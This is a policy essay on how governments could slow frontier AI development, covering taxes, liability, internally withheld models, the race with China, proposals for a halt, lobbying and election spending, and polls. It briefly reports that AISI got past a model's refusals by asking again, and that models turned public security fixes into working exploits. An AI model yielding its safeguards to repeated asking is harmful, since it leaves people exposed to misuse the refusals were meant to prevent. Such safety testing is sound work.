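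The half-speed figure is invented, and the real slowdown could be smaller. Anthropic says its new protections have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that is right and the protections last, Chinese developers will soon get much less help from American models even without an American pause, so a pause would slow them less. They may also become less dependent on American hardware, since Ahmed reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips.

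Followers could also gain customers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If the six gained a tenth of the two American companies' revenue, they would roughly double their own. They would still need a supplier willing and able to sell them chips.

### Open-weight releases and state projects

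Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no policy can take them back. People can run copies on their own computers without paying a tax on tokens or obeying a recall, and they can remove the safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it got past the model's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

The copies are also cheap to run. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it resembled. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

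Levers that reduce revenue would matter less to a company that gives its models away, but someone still has to pay for training, and a training tax or licence would apply to any open-weight developer in the country that imposed it. Open-weight developers also sometimes restrict access to their models. In August, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), though by October Epoch was ranking it as the best open-weight model for hacking.

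If measures to reduce incentives slowed only the developers of closed models, people defending computer systems would have less time to prepare. They can now use the best closed models for several months before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

A state project would escape almost every lever. A government doesn't need profits, customers or insurance, and people often can't sue it without its consent. It would need the same engineers and chips as the frontier developers, so it would probably hire those developers, and working for the government could protect them from lawsuits too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many claims over designs that the government had approved. Officials who regard AI as vital to security might start such a project because levers had made private development unprofitable.

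### Keeping the model inside the company

A developer can avoid a measure aimed at public release by using its best model only internally. The developer then earns nothing from customers for that model, but can still use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor.

In the first example of the developer's decision, training cost 10 and the strategic value of staying ahead was 4. Suppose a model kept inside the company provides half of that strategic value, or 2, and that all costs other than training arise only on release. Once the model exists, releasing it gains the developer 13.5 and withholding it gains 2, so a charge on release of more than 11.5 would keep it inside. If the developer knew about the charge before training, any charge above 3.5 would stop it from building the model, because neither releasing the model nor keeping it inside would recover the training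 cost of 10.

A release charge therefore discourages training as long as internal use is worth less than the cost of training. That may change. If models become good enough at AI research that internal use is worth 12, the developer gains 2 by training a model that it never releases, and no charge on release can prevent this. A charge of more than 2 on training would prevent it if release is already ruled out.

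Long-term computing contracts make purely internal models more likely. If a developer must pay for its chips anyway and could earn only 4 by using them for something else, it will train an internal model worth more than 4.

| Lever | Does it apply to a model kept inside the company? |
|---|---|
| Tax on computing or data used for training | Yes |
| Tax on revenue or on tokens sold | No |
| Boycotts and buyers' conditions | No |
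| Liability | Only if the model harms someone outside who can prove it |
| Insurance or official approval required before release | No |
| Insurance or official approval required before training | Yes |
| Power to suspend models under the FRONTIER Act | Yes |
| Power to suspend models under the AI Kill Switch Act | No, because it covers systems offered to others |

Withholding a model prevents criminals from misusing it, unless they steal it, but doesn't prevent accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. It may also speed up the development that the measure was meant to slow. If a withheld model makes research 50% faster, a developer that delays release for six months completes nine months' worth of research. Outsiders would then know less about how far ahead the developer was.

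Delaying release could help the United States keep its lead over China. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held back their models for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The delay could also leave American officials less able to judge what their own companies have built. Requiring companies to report on internal models would reduce this problem.

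Measures that apply to training avoid these difficulties but are harder to target by risk, because nobody knows during training how dangerous the finished model will be. Officials also have less to check a company's records against if no customer ever sees the model, though they could compare them with the company's electricity use and the chips it rents.

### The argument over China

The most common objection to acting alone is that China would take the lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's argument that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. David Sacks thinks the lead is six to nine months and has said that "every month counts".

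Amodei's argument allows for some slowing, but when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian suspects that no lead would ever feel large enough, because people keep finding new Chinese advantages to fear. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but that doesn't make up for its shortage of advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

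Other critics say that racing isn't in either country's interest. They argue that it raises the risks of nuclear conflict and of losing control of AI, that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, and that cooperation or careful deterrence would bring most of the same benefits. A government that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely has less reason to accept this, but even that government should value winning less if the winner might not be able to dominate.

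Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines two countries that could build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He supposes the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds it first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is certain to rush, rushing to build it first looks better. If the rival holds back, whether to rush depends on how bad it would be to share power.

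Suppose a country values a world it leads at 1 and a world its rival leads at v, and that if neither rushes, the result is halfway between them. Rushing alone is worth 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so holding back is better if v is more than about 0.11. A country would therefore rush while its rival held back only if it thought a world led by the rival was worth less than about a ninth as much as one it led.

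Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint within a country than between countries, though "still fairly pessimistic in a more absolute sense". A national government can already make all its companies follow the same rules, and no equivalent exists globally. He also worries that an international body strong enough to enforce restraint would concentrate too much power. These points support starting with domestic measures, but he says their effect will be limited while other countries continue development.

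### The case for an enforceable halt

Some people think weaker measures are too dangerous to rely on. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Countries would then use it to halt frontier development until researchers could justify continuing, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects AI to cause human extinction by default. They rate four possible futures by risk:

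| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Most incentive measures would leave the world in the third row, with companies still deciding what to build. A company that pays a tax or expects to win its lawsuits can go ahead, and if the next model could kill everyone, one company's misjudgement is enough to cause that. An effective halt would also prevent displacement to rivals, other countries and internal use all at once.

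The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they depend on how likely disaster is without a halt. Someone who put the chance at 5% might not give up decades of medical progress to avoid it. A halt also requires the kind of agreement between rivals that levers were supposed to make unnecessary. The two approaches do overlap, because counting chips well enough to tax training is also part of checking a halt.

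### Market access, border charges and agreements

A country can impose legal obligations on any developer that sells in its market, as the European Union does, so that a developer can't avoid them by moving its offices. This works best on companies that need the market. A Chinese developer that gives its models away has little to lose, but the US government could impose the obligations on American cloud companies that host those models. Businesses that run the models on their own chips would still not be covered.

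Border charges make importers pay what domestic producers pay. The EU began charging for the carbon in imported steel, cement and some other goods in 2026. In Branger and Quirion's review, such charges reduced the average share of emissions that moved abroad from 14% to 6%.

An equivalent for AI would be weaker. Suppose a country taxes training at 20% of its cost. A domestic developer that spends $10 billion would pay $2 billion. A foreign developer that spends $1 billion and makes a tenth of its sales in the country would owe $20 million, and officials would have to trust its account of how it trained the model. If the model is free to download, there is no sale to tax.

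Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* that national AI safety standards could come before agreements between states. Countries already set safety standards for drugs and aircraft to protect their own people. If the United States and China each did the same for AI, both would have a reason to press other countries to follow. This approach requires each government to believe that uncontrollable AI would threaten it even if its own companies built it.

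A government that fears going first could pass a charge that rises only when its rival adopts the same one. This suits Carlsmith's example, where each country prefers to hold back if the other does. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, but a matching charge would also require a way to check foreign data centres. Checking is easier for now because chips are concentrated in a few countries and in large buildings. As training becomes more efficient, inspectors will have to look for smaller sites.

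## Whether governments will adopt such measures

Being able to check data centres is useful only if a government wants to make general models less profitable. The companies that would pay for such a measure have strong reasons to fight it, while most of the people it would protect have little reason to campaign for it. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

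Suppose a tax would cost six frontier developers $20 billion a year and spare 340 million Americans $60 billion a year in expected harm. Each developer would lose about $3.3 billion a year, so spending $100 million to fight the tax would pay off within a year if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by more than 3 percentage points. Each American would gain about $176 a year, whether or not they had helped to pass the tax. People in other countries and future generations would benefit too, but they can't vote in American elections.

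Small, rich industries do sometimes lose. Governments tax tobacco heavily, for example, though it took decades of evidence about smoking to get there.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI nearly doubled its spending on federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The watchdog group POGO found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that these two companies and the chip designer Nvidia together spent 61% more that quarter than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone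 spent $5.9 million.

These sums are tiny for such companies. At its October run rate, Anthropic earns $2.11 million in less than 15 minutes, so it could easily spend a hundred times as much if a bill seriously threatened its business.

The industry has spent more on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees opposed to AI laws that differ from state to state, started in August 2025 and says it raised $125 million by the end of that year (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money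 not be spent on elections.

UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives CNBC's count of the money each side had spent on candidates for Congress by 20 October 2026:

| | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | $26 million | $8 million |
| Groups that want stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

The groups that want safeguards therefore spent slightly more. This doesn't fit one campaigner's claim, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money" opposes regulation. But part of the money for safeguards comes from people at a frontier developer, who may not want rules that would make their own company unprofitable.

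Money didn't reliably win elections either. The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety bill, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. He lost by 39% to 35%. In November, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina lost despite $4.8 million from two pro-industry committees, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Republicans did badly across the country, so her defeat is only weak evidence that voters punish candidates for taking AI money.

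The spending may matter more for its effect on politicians who see what happened to Bores and decide to avoid the subject. One critic of the industry, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, thinks the spending was meant to have this effect.

### Stock markets and public budgets

Roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. If a new tax or liability law cut the price of those shares by a quarter and other shares didn't change, the whole market would fall by 10%. Savers would see the loss the same day but would never see a disaster that the law had prevented, so politicians would get more blame than credit for passing it.

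Governments also collect taxes on the profits, wages and share gains that AI produces. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government $561 billion in extra tax revenue by 2035, because businesses would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, the extra revenue comes to roughly 1% of federal revenue a year. Fear of a market crash is probably a bigger obstacle to such measures than lost tax revenue, and that fear will grow if investors keep putting more money into AI.

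### What governments have done so far

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic said that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings and applied strict standards even to basic functions. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

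A year later Newsom signed California's current transparency law, which is milder and has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $1 billion for a model trained with $10 billion of computing. The current law lacks these larger penalties, which were the part of SB 1047 most likely to change a developer's decision.

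The federal government has tried to stop states from going even that far. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but federal pressure has had some effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier developers failed after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

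Congress has been less willing to help. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and by December 2026 no federal statute had overridden those laws. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, defeated a sitting state senator in his party's primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and Keith reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises from frontier developers. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have board committees review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes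 that it has no enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Even without a new law, the administration might make harm more expensive for developers. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies, and that a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them. But Trump has shown no interest in slowing development. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that it had some bad elements and needed care, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

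Talks with China haven't changed this. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* says the American aims are to avoid misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and have each side warn the other of serious incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA reports that no written statement included this. A shared charge on training would require much more than these agreements, though a working incident channel might make later ones easier.

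### What voters want

Polls suggest that voters are more cautious than their government. In a 2026 CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules for it, and 32% preferred to continue without a pause. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules.

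The wording of the questions probably contributed to these majorities. CNBC's question mentioned no downside of pausing, and Gallup's mentioned only slower progress. People might answer differently if the question mentioned smaller pensions or the loss of a product they use every day.

In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The question combined AI with data centres, so the 56% includes voters angry about electricity bills as well as those afraid of extinction. HR NEWS reports that AI doesn't yet rank high among the issues that decide people's votes. Both can be true, since people may call an issue important when asked about it directly but still put the cost of living first.

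The elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029. If every member voted and all Democrats agreed, overriding a veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders are also resisting a special committee on AI because it would reduce their power. States may act sooner because Democrats took full control of six more state governments. However, the president's task force could challenge their laws.

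### Developers who want to slow down

Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside the industry. The petition "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,200 employees, has supporters at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Axios, Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Many of the signatories own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which makes it more likely that they are sincere.

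In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for a deliberate slowdown. He warned that in as little as six months AI agents could be capable of shutting down the internet, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Altman has also said that slowing down as models become more capable is "in everyone's interest". But Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, accused Silicon Valley's established companies of trying to shape the rules for themselves. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and permission to cooperate.

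A company's call for everyone to slow down doesn't show that it would accept lower profits. In the earlier example of two racing developers, even a developer that cared only about money could want a joint slowdown. The company's support for a measure that left it worse off would be better evidence.

Amodei went some way towards this in 2025, when he suggested that the government might take 3% of AI companies' revenue and admitted that this was against his economic interest. Suppose the developer in the first example had $24 billion of revenue and spent half of it on running the model. The tax would cost it $0.72 billion, about a fifth of its gain from building, so it would still build. Anthropic has also supported disclosure rules, which cost it little. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for the largest harms. Neither company has yet supported a measure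 that would make its next general model a bad investment.

### Competition law

A joint slowdown could also be illegal. American courts usually condemn agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage developers from working together on safety, even if they would win. He suggests legislation or official guidance clarifying what they may do.

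*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations and that senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, though OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection for sharing information, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (UA.News, 2026).

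Current and former antitrust officials mostly agree that safety work needs no exemption. They can point to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that this policy doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, as a slowdown requires.

Antitrust law is much less of a problem for measures that change incentives than for agreements between developers, because developers can pay a tax or obey a licensing rule without agreeing with each other. They can also legally lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down, without needing an antitrust exemption.

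### Whether regulation would make things worse

Governments that do regulate AI may do it badly. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that governments favour small, organised groups, neglect harms that fall abroad or after the next election, and want powerful weapons. He points out that they restricted civilian nuclear power while racing to build nuclear bombs, and expects them to treat AI the same way. He also says that an American environmental law now gives oil and gas projects exemptions that solar and wind farms don't get.

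One reader replied that companies are no better because they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners do care about the future, since a farmer who ruins the soil gets less when selling the farm. This argument holds for damage to the farm itself, but the sale price doesn't fall if the farmer poisons a river that other people drink from, and catastrophic harm from AI would mostly fall on people other than the developer's owners.

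*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses invented stories to describe how safety rules could fail. In one, a safety researcher worries about a model's unexplored abilities, but her manager orders her to work only on fixing its face recognition, because outdated rules require that fix before release. In another, officials approve computing power for defence contractors but not for a small group doing harmless safety research. In a third, a licensing law drives out open-weight models and doubles the profits of the largest companies.

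These stories mostly concern rules that require officials to approve particular projects. A tax on training or strict liability would give officials fewer such decisions to get wrong, although companies could still lobby for exemptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, similarly argues in reply to Tabarrok that a complete pause would be harder for companies to capture than a complicated set of tests. He thinks his minimum proposal, making companies report what their internal models can do, would at least prevent secret projects.

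Kokotajlo accepts that regulation often fails but thinks doing nothing is more dangerous. Richard Ngo replies that the answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is without regulation. Suppose strict government control would halve the risk from AI but add a 6% risk of its own, from dictatorship or incompetent management. Someone who put the original risk at 80% would expect it to fall to 46%, while someone who put it at 10% would expect it to rise to 11%. The second person might still support a tax or a liability law, which would give the government much less control over the technology.
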